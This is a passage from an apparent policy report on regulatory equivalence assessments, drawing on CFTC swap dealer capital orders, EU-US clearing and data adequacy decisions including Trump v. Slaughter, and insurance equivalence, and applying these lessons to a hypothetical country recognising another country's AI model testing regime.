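But an equivalence test that hardly any country passes also causes problems. Firms repeat testing, consumers pay more, and governments that feel unfairly treated may refuse to cooperate in return. An importing country can also use a demanding test to protect its own producers. In statements attached to the CFTC's orders, one commissioner argued that respect for partner regulators strengthens market stability, and another credited the comparability decisions with reducing market fragmentation.

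The small number of food safety decisions suggests that a demanding test can make recognition rare, but it doesn't prove the importers were wrong to refuse. Some exporters may not have had enough evidence, and others may have found cheaper ways to gain access. The WTO committee acknowledged that countries may have quicker ways to expand trade.

Another reason to be flexible about methods for testing AI is that nobody yet knows which ones work best. If A insisted on outside evaluators, it might reject a state institute that finds more faults than they do. This uncertainty does not justify accepting worse results, because A can be flexible about who does the testing and still require it to find dangerous faults.

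A few gaps in B's incident reports would do little harm, so A can tolerate them. Before letting B's developers release models without a further check, A should set a minimum for detection, allow only a small shortfall in the overall result and require B to prove that it meets both conditions. A should publish these figures before it sees B's results, because otherwise it could adjust them to get the answer it wants.

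## Comparing unlike rules provision by provision

After choosing a test, the assessing authority has to apply it to two sets of rules that rarely match. This is mostly desk work. In two finance decisions, regulators found rules comparable even though they contained different numbers. The CFTC decided whether derivatives dealers in Europe could follow European capital rules instead of American ones, and the European Commission decided whether American clearing houses collected enough collateral.

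### How foreign swap dealers apply

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a variable one. A firm that deals in swaps can fail if prices move against it or its customers default. US law therefore makes dealers hold capital, meaning shareholders' money and some long-term debt that can absorb losses. The CFTC sets the requirement for dealers that aren't supervised by a US banking regulator. A dealer in Frankfurt that registers with the CFTC must already meet European capital rules, and substituted compliance saves it from calculating its capital again by American methods.

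The CFTC announced its approach to foreign swap rules in July 2013. That December it made its first comparability determinations, for Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland, on matters such as risk management and record-keeping. Determinations on capital came much later, because the CFTC adopted its own capital rules for swap dealers only in 2020. In July 2024 it published four capital orders, for Japan, Mexico, the UK, and France and Germany together. The order for France and Germany, *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2024), shows in detail how the CFTC compares rules.

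Three trade associations applied on behalf of the EU dealers in September 2021 and filed the description of European rules and supervision that Rule 23.106 requires. The CFTC treats an application as an assurance that the foreign laws are in force and that the description is complete. If the description is wrong, the order may be invalid, so applicants have a good reason to be accurate, but they still choose what to emphasise. CFTC staff checked the citations against the European laws and obtained translations of French and German provisions where necessary.

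The CFTC considers the scope, objectives, outcomes and enforcement of the foreign rules, and can weigh anything else it finds relevant, such as whether the two regulators have agreed to cooperate. It sorts capital rules into four areas: what counts as capital, how much a dealer needs, which financial reports the dealer files, and when the dealer must warn its supervisor of trouble. Because the CFTC compares the rules by area, one American rule can correspond to several European provisions, or to part of one.

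A positive order covers a dealer only after the dealer notifies the CFTC and staff confirm that the foreign rules legally bind it. A dealer that isn't bound by those rules can't qualify by following them voluntarily. An AI authority that copied this requirement would turn away a developer that merely promised to follow country B's code.

The assessment took 33 months from application to decision and covered three registered firms, the European arms of Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. That is a lot of work for three firms, although CFTC staff expect to reuse the analysis if dealers from other EU countries apply. There are about as few frontier AI developers, so an AI authority should expect a similar amount of work per firm.

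### The figures side by side

American rules offer dealers three ways to calculate capital. The applicants asked for a comparison with only one of them, which follows the rules for US bank holding companies. This made the task easier, because both that method and the EU's bank rulebook are consistent with standards from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors. The main requirements in the CFTC order are:

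| Requirement | US, bank-based method | EU, bank rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum of common equity | $20 million | €5 million |
| Common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | 6.5% | 7% (4.5% plus a 2.5% buffer) |
| Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 8% | 10.5% (8% plus the same buffer) |
| Capital as a share of margin on uncleared swaps | 8% | No such rule |
| Capital as a share of all exposures, ignoring risk | No such rule | 3% |
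| Liquidity | A risk management programme, but no set amount | Enough to cover 30 days of stress, plus stable long-term funding |

Common equity is mostly shareholders' money, which takes losses first. Risk-weighted assets are what the firm owns and is owed, with riskier items counting for more. The EU is stricter on these ratios, but its fixed minimum is much lower and it has no rule about swap margin.

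To interpret the percentages, an assessor needs to know what they apply to. If an American dealer has $250,000 of easily traded shares, the CFTC explains that the standard charge for market risk on them is 15 percent, or $37,500. The rules multiply this charge by 12.5 before taking 8 percent of it. Because 12.5 × 0.08 = 1, the dealer needs the full $37,500 in capital, rather than 8 percent of the shares' value, which would be $20,000.

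The European percentages also apply to a wider base. EU dealers must include a charge for operational risk, such as losses from failed systems or fraud. US dealers include one only if they use their own models for credit risk. So the real gap between 10.5 percent in the EU and 8 percent in the US can be wider than 2.5 percentage points.

### Filling one gap and accepting another

The CFTC treated the two weaker points of the EU rulebook differently. It closed the gap in the fixed minimum by adding a condition that EU dealers always hold at least $20 million in common equity. This probably cost the three firms nothing, because their filings showed that they all already held far more.

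The American rule on swap margin was harder to compare because EU law has nothing like it. When parties trade a swap without a clearing house between them, the dealer generally collects collateral, called initial margin, in case the other side defaults. The American rule adds up the margin a dealer would collect on all its uncleared swaps, including some exempt from margin rules, and requires it to hold capital of at least 8 percent of the total.

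The CFTC went back to its reasons for adopting the rule. It had wanted dealers to hold capital against operational, legal and liquidity risks as well as trading losses, and had used margin as a "proxy, not an exact measure" of those risks. It then looked for European provisions with the same purpose and found the operational risk charge and the liquidity requirements. The applicants also pointed to the 2.5 percent buffer and the 3 percent rule. The CFTC concluded that the European rules as a whole achieved a comparable outcome, and it did not require EU dealers to meet the American margin test.

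Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that nobody had shown this with figures. It wanted the CFTC to examine whether the European charges would cover the amounts the American rule requires. The CFTC answered that a strict comparison of amounts was unwarranted, since other countries may cover the same risks in other ways.

Suppose a dealer's total risk exposure under EU rules is $1 billion, so it needs $105 million of capital. The American margin test requires more than this only if the dealer's margin total exceeds $105 million ÷ 0.08, or about $1.31 billion. If the margin total is $1 billion, the American test requires $80 million and the EU rules are stricter. If it is $2 billion, the American test requires $160 million, $55 million more than the EU rules. Which regime is stricter therefore depends on the dealer, and a dealer with many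 uncleared swaps and few other risks gains most from substituted compliance.

The CFTC was right that a European dealer can be safe without matching an approximate American figure. But with only three firms to consider, it could have asked each for its margin total and checked whether the missing rule would have required more capital. If not, the dispute about purposes would hardly have mattered. If one firm would have needed much more capital under the American test, the CFTC would have had a reason to examine the operational risk charge more closely.

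The final order has 26 conditions. Seven limit the order to dealers under the laws and supervisors that the CFTC assessed. Ten require warnings of particular events, such as a 30 percent fall in a dealer's spare capital. Two require copies of financial reports, and two are administrative. The other five resemble American duties: the $20 million minimum, up-to-date books, a monthly schedule of financial positions, a monthly report on who holds margin, and a signed statement that each filing is correct.

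Better Markets saw the conditions as an admission that the regimes were not comparable, and accused the CFTC of in effect rewriting European law. The CFTC replied that Rule 23.106 allows conditions and that most of these only require dealers to give it information. The objection has some force for the $20 million minimum, which is the American rule applied to European firms. It is weaker for the other conditions, because a dealer still calculates its capital once, by European methods. If the CFTC had needed to add a dozen capital requirements, refusing to find the regimes comparable would have been more honest.

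Another commenter, William Harrington, wanted the CFTC to ban dealers from using a clause found in some swaps with issuers of structured debt. Under the clause, a dealer that defaults is paid after the issuer's noteholders. He argued that foreign margin rules often leave these swaps without collateral. The CFTC noted that both regimes require more capital against swaps without collateral, and said that any extra charge for the clause would be a matter for its own capital rules. That seems right, because A should change its own law before asking B to forbid something A allows.

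### A second European rulebook

The 2024 order left out one of the four EU dealers then registered with the CFTC. Large EU investment firms follow the bank rulebook, but most firms with less than €15 billion in assets follow a simpler one that took effect in 2021. Goldman Sachs's Paris dealer had to move to the simpler rulebook in March 2024, after the CFTC had proposed its order, and the dealer applied separately that September. In May 2026 the CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2026) approved substituted compliance under the simpler rulebook too, subject to conditions.

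Under the simpler rulebook, a firm must hold capital at least equal to the highest of three amounts, rather than a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. The amounts are a fixed €750,000, a quarter of the firm's overheads for the previous year, and the sum of charges for its activities. These charges cover risks to clients, to markets and to the firm itself. For a firm with relevant overheads of €40 million and activity charges of €60 million, the three amounts are €750,000, €10 million and €60 million, so it must hold at least €60 million. At least 56 percent of this requirement, or €33.6 million, must be met with common equity.

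The CFTC compared this formula with the same American bank-based method. The fixed minimum was even further below $20 million, but the applicant said that its activity charges would probably determine how much it had to hold. The CFTC found that the two sets of rules had comparable objectives and accepted comparable kinds of capital. In some respects the European rules were stricter. To count as capital, subordinated debt, which a firm repays only after its other debts, generally has to run for at least five years in the EU and one year in the US. The EU rules also require firms to hold a minimum of liquid assets and bar them from using their own models for credit risk.

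The CFTC reviewed only French law and the French supervisor. A dealer in another EU country would have to apply separately, even under the same EU rulebook, because part of that rulebook is a directive that each country writes into its own law. In Britain, CFTC (2024) covers dealers under the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and the largest investment firms. Dealers under the Financial Conduct Authority still depend on temporary relief while the CFTC reviews their rules. Newsroom America's *CFTC Extends No-Action Relief on Capital Reporting for U.K. Nonbank Swap Dealers* (2026) reported the latest extension, in December 2026.

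An AI authority would face the same problem in the United States, where several states have their own laws on frontier developers. It would have to assess the law that binds each developer, because a finding about "the United States" would be too broad.

### Two days net or one day gross

The dispute over American central counterparties, or clearing houses, concerned margin on futures and other exchange-traded derivatives. Clearing members are the firms that deal directly with a clearing house, for themselves and for clients. When a member defaults, the clearing house needs time to close the member's positions, and it can lose money if prices move in the meantime. Initial margin is meant to cover that loss.

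EU rules required margin to cover two days of price movements, but let a clearing house collect it on the net position of a member's clients, so that one client's bet on rising prices offset another's bet on falling prices. American rules required only one day's margin for futures, but clearing houses had to collect it gross, calculating each client's margin separately and adding up the results.

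European clearing houses worried that the shorter period let American rivals charge less. American regulators replied that gross collection usually brought in more money. If the EU had refused recognition, European banks would have needed much more capital for their business with American clearing houses. Negotiations lasted about three years, until Jonathan Hill, the EU's commissioner for financial services, and Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, announced a common approach in February 2016.

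A simple example shows why both sides had a case. Suppose one day's margin on a futures contract is $1,000. If daily price changes are independent, the typical size of the total change grows with the square root of time, so two days' margin is $1,000 × √2, or about $1,414. A clearing member has two clients. Client X has bought 100 contracts, and client Y has sold some of the same contracts.

| Contracts Y has sold | One day, gross | Two days, net |
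|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $141,400 |
| 10 | $110,000 | $127,300 |
| 40 | $140,000 | $84,900 |
| 100 | $200,000 | $0 |

Suppose Y has bought *L* contracts and sold a smaller number, *S*. The two methods collect the same amount when *L* + *S* = √2 × (*L* − *S*), which is when *S* is about 17 percent of *L*. Below that point the European method collects more, and above it the American method does. In a crisis, prices may keep moving in one direction, and two days' margin might then need to be twice one day's, which would raise the break-even point to a third.

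The source of the money matters as well as the total. With 40 contracts sold, the American method collects $140,000, including $40,000 from Y. If the law stops the clearing house from using Y's money to cover X's losses, only $100,000 is available to cover them. A two-day fall of $1,414 per contract would cost X $141,400.

The comparison is simpler for a clearing member's own positions because they have a single owner. There are no separate clients whose margin could add up to more than the net amount, so two days' margin is always about 41 percent higher than one day's, as in the first row of the table.

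In Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377 of March 2016, the European Commission accepted one day's gross margin for clients' positions but made recognition conditional on two days' margin for clearing members' own positions in exchange-traded derivatives. American clearing houses also needed measures to keep margin from rising too sharply in a crisis, and enough resources to survive the default of the two members to which they were most exposed. The Commission exempted agricultural derivatives traded and cleared in the United States because these have few links to the wider financial system.

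The conditions concerned the clearing houses' own internal rules, so each clearing house that wanted EU recognition could adopt them without a change in American law. The CFTC made a comparability determination for European clearing houses the same month. The European Commission had accepted the American method for foreign clearing houses, so it had little reason to deny it to European ones. Soon afterwards it amended EU standards to let them also use one day's gross margin for clients' exchange-traded positions, within limits.

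### Using the same method elsewhere

The two regulators worked in much the same way, and another authority could follow these steps:

1. **Name the objective of each domestic rule.** The CFTC describes the aim of its capital rules as the safety and soundness of dealers. Almost any capital rule serves that aim, including a weak one. "Hold 8 percent of swap margin" is too narrow, because only a copy would match it. "Cover losses from failed systems and legal disputes" is specific enough to test and still leaves room for other methods.

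2. **Map the foreign provisions to that objective.** A's rule that developers must hire outside evaluators has at least two purposes, to find dangerous capabilities and to stop developers from grading their own work. B's state institute may serve both. If B instead let developers test their own models under official guidelines, it might serve the first but not the second.

3. **List the gaps, and note where the foreign rules are stricter.** The authority should avoid using one foreign strength to excuse several gaps. If B's strict incident reporting makes up for slower official warnings, A shouldn't count it again as a substitute for testing before release.

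4. **Decide what to do about each gap.** The authority can add a condition, accept the gap because another provision covers the risk, or leave the area out of the finding. A condition works best for something that a firm can do by itself. A dealer can hold another $15 million and a clearing house can change its margin rules, but a developer can't give its home supervisor new powers.

In both cases the results were measured in money. Although the rules had quite different structures, a regulator could apply each of them to the same portfolio, compare the amounts, and find the point at which one became stricter than the other. It could also express a condition as a number. A shared measure doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, as the CFTC's treatment of the swap margin rule shows, but it let Better Markets identify exactly which calculation was missing.

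A few AI rules also share a measure. If A requires incident reports within three days and B allows fifteen, A can add a condition that B's developers send A a copy of each report within three days. But if A requires a permit before release and B requires a published safety plan, the two requirements have no common measure.

The nearest substitute is to apply both sets of rules to the same cases. Suppose a developer finds shortly before release that its model gives useful help with making a pathogen. A would work out from each text who must be told, how soon, and whether anyone can stop the release. It could then do the same for a developer that hides the result. Two careful assessors might still disagree about which regime handled the cases better, but they could at least identify the provision they disagreed about.

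## Checking that the foreign rules work in practice

Two countries with identical rules can get very different results if only one enforces them. After comparing the texts, an assessing authority therefore has to examine the foreign supervisor and the remedies people have when something goes wrong. EU adequacy decisions on personal data show how difficult this is. The European Commission has found American data protection adequate three times. The EU Court of Justice annulled the first two findings, and in June 2026 a US Supreme Court ruling removed one of the safeguards behind the third.

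### The procedure in Article 45

*Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) lists three groups of factors that the European Commission must weigh before it adopts an adequacy decision under Article 45 of the data protection regulation. The first covers the country's laws and courts, including its respect for human rights, its public authorities' access to personal data, and the redress open to individuals. The second is supervision by one or more independent authorities, and the third is the country's international commitments. Article 45 refers to the "existence and effective functioning" of these authorities, so one with a good founding law but no staff shouldn't count.

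A decision goes through four stages:

1. The Commission publishes a draft.
2. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, gives an opinion that does not bind the Commission.
3. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft in a committee.
4. The Commission adopts the decision as an implementing act.

The Commission asked for the board's opinion on Brazil on 5 September 2025 and received the 145-page opinion on 4 November. It adopted the decision on 26 January 2026, less than five months after its request. That period doesn't include the work of studying Brazilian law and drafting the decision, so an AI authority should expect a whole assessment to take longer.

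By September 2026 the Commission's list contained sixteen countries and territories, plus the European Patent Organisation. Some findings are narrow. Canada's covers only commercial organisations subject to its private-sector privacy law, and the US finding covers only companies that join a particular scheme.

### Why the court annulled two American findings

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the Commission has relied on voluntary schemes. Under the current one, a company declares to the Department of Commerce that it follows a set of privacy principles, publicly commits to them and renews its declaration every year. If it breaks that commitment, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can take action against it.

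But a company's promise doesn't bind the intelligence agencies, which can obtain data that American companies hold. The EU Court of Justice struck down the first two schemes for this reason. The European Commission approved Safe Harbor in July 2000, and the court annulled that decision in October 2015, in a case started by the Austrian activist Max Schrems. The court objected to laws that gave public authorities general access to the content of communications, and to the lack of any legal remedy for the people affected.

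The replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from July 2016 to July 2020, when the court found in its second *Schrems* judgment that American surveillance powers were disproportionate and that Europeans still had too little redress. They could complain to an ombudsperson in the State Department, but this official reported to the Secretary of State, had no particular protection against dismissal and could not give the intelligence services binding orders.

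Christakis, Propp and Swire point out in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that both judgments were based on surveillance and redress. How companies handled the data and how well the FTC supervised them did not decide either case.

### A review court inside the executive

In October 2022 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits how American agencies intercept communications. They may collect data in bulk only for specific intelligence priorities that targeted collection cannot meet. The order and a regulation from the attorney general created the Data Protection Review Court. A complaint from Europe goes first to a civil liberties officer within the intelligence community. The court can then review the officer's decision and issue a binding ruling.

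Despite its name, the review court is part of the Department of Justice. The regulation protects its independence. The attorney general appoints judges from outside the government for fixed terms, does not supervise their daily work, and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. Before appointing them, the attorney general consults the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a separate watchdog for surveillance programmes.

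An ordinary court would have looked more convincing, but American federal courts hear cases only from people who can show they have suffered an injury, which many targets of secret surveillance can't do. Congress could have created a special court by statute, but Christakis and colleagues think opponents would almost certainly have challenged the legal status of its judges. The executive therefore bound itself by regulations, which US Supreme Court precedent requires it to obey for as long as they remain in force.

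The European Commission accepted these changes and adopted the Data Privacy Framework, its third finding that US data protection was adequate, on 10 July 2023. The decision went against the European Parliament's non-binding advice, and some critics suspected that trade interests had too much influence on it.

### What the General Court decided

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the third finding. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025.

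Latombe argued that the review court was not an independent tribunal because it depended on the executive. According to Pingen and Wahl, the General Court answered that the review court is separate from the officer whose decisions it reviews, and that the limits on dismissing its judges resemble those for US federal judges. The General Court acknowledged that Congress had not created the review court. But essential equivalence concerns the strength of the safeguards, and the judges found that the order and the regulation together provided strong enough safeguards.

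Latombe also objected that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The General Court held that later review was enough. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, considers this standard less demanding than the Court of Justice's approach to surveillance by EU member states.

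The court found that the United States ensured adequate protection only as of "the date of adoption of the contested decision", according to IDPC's *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. That date was in July 2023, more than two years before the judgment.

The General Court relied on one safeguard that had already weakened, the attorney general's duty to consult the oversight board. The court described the board as independent in practice, but President Donald Trump had removed its Democratic members in early 2025, which Allioui notes left it unable to function. Litigation over the removals continues. According to *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026), the president dismissed two members without cause, and their case was before an appeals court in November.

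Allioui argues that the General Court departed from precedent, because the Court of Justice had previously judged adequacy decisions on the situation at the time of the case. Judging the decision on the situation in 2023 has some merit, since the Commission could not have known then whom a later president would dismiss. But it makes the judgment poor evidence of how well the safeguards work now. Anyone who relies on a court's approval of an old assessment should check what has changed since.

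### The ruling on the Federal Trade Commission

The 2023 decision also described the FTC as independent. Five commissioners led the agency, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued over her dismissal.

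On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Six of the nine justices held that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from dismissal, because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and the majority considered all of these powers executive. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners.

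The powers that made the FTC useful as a supervisor therefore prevented it from being independent. An assessor who wants a foreign supervisor to have both enforcement powers and independence may be asking for something the country's constitution forbids. The majority suggested that a body with only investigative and informative powers might be different. On that reasoning, Congress could perhaps protect the head of a federal institute from removal if the institute only tests AI models, but probably not if it can also fine developers or stop a release.

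The European Commission could have foreseen this. It cited the statute accurately, but the statute's legal foundation was already weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) traces how the Supreme Court had narrowed the 1935 precedent over several decades. In 2020, three years before the adequacy decision, the justices wrote that one of the precedent's main conclusions had "not withstood the test of time".

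A month after the ruling, Talus (2026) wrote *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter on behalf of the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities. She asked the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affects the adequacy decision, but did not call for the decision's suspension or say that it was invalid.

### Does the third finding still hold?

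The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, went further. In its letter *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), sent the day after the ruling, he asked the Commission to plan an orderly repeal with a transition period. He argued that the EU treaties require an independent data protection authority and that the US Constitution now prohibits one. No other American body could take over, because the private dispute services lack general enforcement powers and the ruling also covers other federal agencies.

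To show how much depended on the FTC, noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 references to it in the adequacy decision. The count includes every mention, whether or not it concerns the agency's independence. The few passages describing the commissioners' protection from dismissal are better evidence.

Max Noll reaches a similar conclusion about the FTC in *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). He cites an earlier case against Germany, in which the EU Court of Justice required data protection authorities to be independent of government even when they supervise only private firms. The court feared political influence would stop them from acting impartially. The US Supreme Court didn't squarely decide whether the president can also give the FTC direct orders, but Noll thinks the power to dismiss commissioners is enough to fail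 the European standard.

Schrems thinks the problem will last until the EU treaties change or the US Constitution is amended or reinterpreted, but Noll suggests that the president could solve it by signing an executive order protecting the FTC's work on European data, much as Biden's order protects the review court. Noll considers this legally possible but politically unlikely.

The dispute over the review court is more technical. Schrems argued that if Congress cannot create an independent executive body, a president cannot do so by internal order either. Christakis and colleagues reply that the ruling stops Congress from limiting the president's power but does not stop presidents from limiting their own. They add that the justices left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary federal judiciary from dismissal. They also classify the review court's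 judges as "inferior officers", who have narrow duties and answer to a department head. Older precedents allow such officers some protection.

The first point seems the most secure. The Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling may have cast doubt on the precedents on inferior officers, and the three dissenting justices saw no clear reason why the majority's logic would not apply to specialised courts. The reply therefore shows that the review court's protection is probably still lawful, but not that it will last, since a later attorney general could change the regulation. The oversight board is also a worrying example, because its dismissed members say their removal violated the same executive order.

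US and EU officials defend the framework. According to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026), Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce said in November that he saw no practical effect. The FTC can still enforce companies' promises, and complaints reach it only after the company, an independent dispute service and arbitrators have had a chance to resolve them. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework and that the situation was under "ongoing assessment".

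Greenstein is right that the FTC kept its powers. But the earlier steps work partly because a company that ignores them could face the FTC, so the last stage matters even if few complaints reach it. Klingvall's point only partly solves the problem, because Article 45 also requires independent supervision of companies.

Sullivan, in *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken*, hopes that a fresh assessment would base the framework on firmer evidence. It could, if the Commission published its reasoning and was prepared to reach an unwelcome answer. Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, think the Commission is unlikely to repeal the finding but see at least a reasonable possibility that the Court of Justice will annul it.

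### The appeal

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, and the court had not ruled by 19 November 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds. He challenges the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, its creation by executive instrument, and the lack of prior approval for bulk collection. He also objects that the president can secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk.

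None of these grounds concerns the FTC, so the Court of Justice could decide the appeal without settling what *Trump v. Slaughter* means for adequacy. A separate challenge from Schrems would raise that question directly, but he had not filed it by mid-November.

Of Latombe's grounds, the one about the executive instrument matters most for assessments in other fields. If the Court of Justice accepts it, some safeguards will need a formal basis in law, however well they are drafted. If the court rejects it, an assessed regime can rely on executive orders and regulations, and the assessing authority will have to judge how stable they are.

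### What an assessor should test

The American findings suggest six things to check: the supervisor's independence, its powers, its resources, its record, the remedies available, and how easily someone could undo each of these. In the running example, country A wants to rely on the state institute that tests AI models in country B.

Independence matters because B's government may want its own developer to succeed. A should find out who appoints and dismisses the institute's director, who sets its budget, and whether a minister can order it to change or delay a test result. A should also check the institute's ties to the developer, since staff who expect to work for the developer later may go easy on it. Accountability to B's voters gives A little protection, because those voters may be happy for a risky model to reach A's market. Independence therefore matters to A even though the Supreme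 Court majority had a reasonable argument that officials whom an elected president can dismiss are more accountable to voters.

The EU treaties require independent supervision of data protection. An AI authority without such a legal duty can treat a foreign regulator's independence as evidence of how it is likely to behave, rather than as a condition that every country must meet in the same form. If B's institute had already delayed a release that the government wanted, A would learn more from that than from a clause about the director's dismissal.

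The powers A should look for depend on how it will use the equivalence finding. The Privacy Shield ombudsperson could receive complaints but could not bind the intelligence services. Likewise, if B's institute can test a model but cannot stop its release, A shouldn't treat the institute's testing as a substitute for approval before release.

The FTC has no express mandate to protect personal data, so it uses its general powers against unfair and deceptive business practices. This works for the Data Privacy Framework because every company promises to follow the same principles. But if each AI developer in B writes its own safety promises, a regulator that can punish only broken promises may be able to do little about a developer that promised almost nothing.

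A needs to compare the supervisor's staff and budget with its workload. The Data Privacy Framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026. Suppose a supervisor investigated 37 of them at random each year and always detected cheating. A company that cheated for a year would have a 1 percent chance of getting caught. If cheating saved it $1 million, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. With a maximum penalty of $10 million, the supervisor would have to investigate more than 370 companies a year to have the same effect.

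This calculation is less useful for frontier AI because there are so few developers. B's institute could examine every one of them and still miss a dangerous capability if its staff lacked the skill, computing power or model access needed for a serious test. A should therefore ask how many people have run such tests, how long they had with each model, and whether they could test it without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter.

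A supervisor's record shows whether it uses its powers, but the cases have to be relevant. The Supreme Court mentioned a $2.5 billion judgment that the FTC won against Amazon in September 2025. President Trump had dismissed the two Democratic commissioners six months earlier, and the agency was still able to act against a very large company. But the case arose under a law on online shopping, so it provides little evidence about the protection of Europeans' data. It also doesn't show what the FTC would do if the president wanted to protect a company.

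A short record is harder to interpret. If B's institute has never objected to a release, every model may have been safe, or the institute may never have looked closely. A can ask for the institute's files on models that passed and check whether the testers found problems and made the developer fix them.

Remedies need to be available to people who know that something has gone wrong. The targets of secret surveillance often can't prove that anyone collected their data, which is why American courts were of so little use to Europeans. Similarly, the public can't tell whether an AI developer hid a bad test result. The developer's employees and A's own evaluators might know. A should check that both groups can make B's institute open an investigation and that someone has to answer them.

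Finally, A should list who could remove each safeguard. For the Data Privacy Framework, the list would look like this:

| Safeguard | Source | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC's power to act against deceptive companies | Act of Congress | Congress changes the law |
| Commissioners' protection from dismissal | Act of Congress | The Supreme Court struck it down in 2026 |
| Limits on bulk collection | Executive order | The president changes or revokes the order |
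| Protection of the review court's judges | Attorney general's regulation | The attorney general changes the regulation |
| Consultation of the oversight board | Executive order and regulation | The president changes the rules, or leaves the board without enough members |
| A company's privacy promises | Yearly declaration | The company leaves the scheme |

The judges' protection survived under a regulation while the commissioners' statutory protection fell, so an assessor who ranked these safeguards by legal form, with acts of Congress first, would have misjudged which would last. A should therefore look for pending court cases and weak precedents as well as the kind of text that contains each safeguard. It should also check whether one person can remove several safeguards at once, as an American president largely can here.

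Some safeguards don't depend on the foreign government. Most transfers from the EU to the United States use standard contracts, according to Christakis and colleagues. The European company that sends the data remains under its own national authority and must stop the transfers if the American recipient can't keep to the contract. These contracts would remain valid if the adequacy decision ended because of the FTC, although a failure of the safeguards against surveillance would affect them too. For AI, A could likewise require domestic companies that build on B's models to stop using them if the developer withholds its test results. A's regulator could enforce that duty even if B's institute lost its independence.

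## Setting conditions, monitoring and withdrawing recognition

An equivalence finding compares two regimes as they stand on one date, and either can change afterwards. Country B might cut the budget of the institute that tests its AI models. Country A might tighten its own law, and B's rules would then fall short even though B had changed nothing. A has to prepare for both possibilities when it writes the finding, because it will have fewer options once firms depend on the finding.

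### Limits at the start

The European Commission can recognise only part of a regime, attach conditions or set an expiry date. In its 2019 policy paper, it says it may do this when some results are unsatisfactory, when supervisors need more experience of working together, or when it expects a new foreign regime to deliver but hasn't yet seen it do so. An AI authority could choose the limit that fits the problem. If B's institute runs good tests of whether models help with weapons but poor tests of whether they help with hacking, A could recognise only the weapons tests. If the only problem is that the institute is new, an expiry date makes more sense, because A will know more in two years.

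Conditions take more work than they seem to because someone has to interpret and police them. The CFTC attached conditions to its July 2024 order for Japanese swap dealers. Eight months later, its staff issued an interpretation of the dealers' reporting duties (CFTC, 2025).

The assessing authority also needs steady information, usually through a cooperation agreement between supervisors. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025), which covers British clearing houses, the Bank of England is expected to give ESMA immediate and continuing access to data on margins, default funds and stress tests. The Bank must also give prompt notice of changes to British rules or supervision. If the British authorities don't cooperate, the Commission can review the finding even if the rules haven't changed. A should include a similar clause, because it can't rely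 on B's tests if B's institute stops answering questions about them.

### Provisional recognition for insurers

EU insurance law offers provisional equivalence to countries that may not meet every criterion for full equivalence. EU insurance groups with subsidiaries in these countries can then use the local capital rules for those subsidiaries when they calculate the group's capital. WiredGov's *Insurance* reports that in 2015 the Commission gave Switzerland full equivalence for an indefinite period and six other countries, including the United States and Brazil, provisional equivalence for ten years.

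The Commission renewed its provisional equivalence finding for the United States in March 2024 and those for Brazil, Japan and Mexico in September 2025. All four now run to the end of 2035, by which time these countries will have held provisional status for twenty years, and the law allows further renewals. *International relations and equivalence*, a page from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, describes the status as available to a country that is making progress towards full equivalence, but the renewals don't require the countries to reach it. An AI authority that grants provisional recognition should list what the other country still lacks for full recognition and set a date for each item.

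The European Commission timed the renewals unevenly. It renewed the American finding more than 21 months before the old one expired, explaining in *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) …/… of 14.3.2024* (2024) that businesses need legal certainty well in advance. It published the renewal for Brazil, Japan and Mexico on 23 December 2025, nine days before the old findings ended.

### The London clearing houses

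When Britain left the EU, European banks were clearing large volumes of derivatives in London. The European Commission recognised British central counterparties in September 2020, but only until June 2022. In February 2022 it extended recognition to June 2025, and in January 2025 to 30 June 2028.

The legal case for renewing recognition was easy to make, because Britain had copied the EU's rules into its own law and the Bank of England was still the supervisor. The practical case was even stronger, because a single British clearing house clears more than 90 percent of centrally cleared euro interest rate derivatives, and ending recognition abruptly could have disrupted the whole market.

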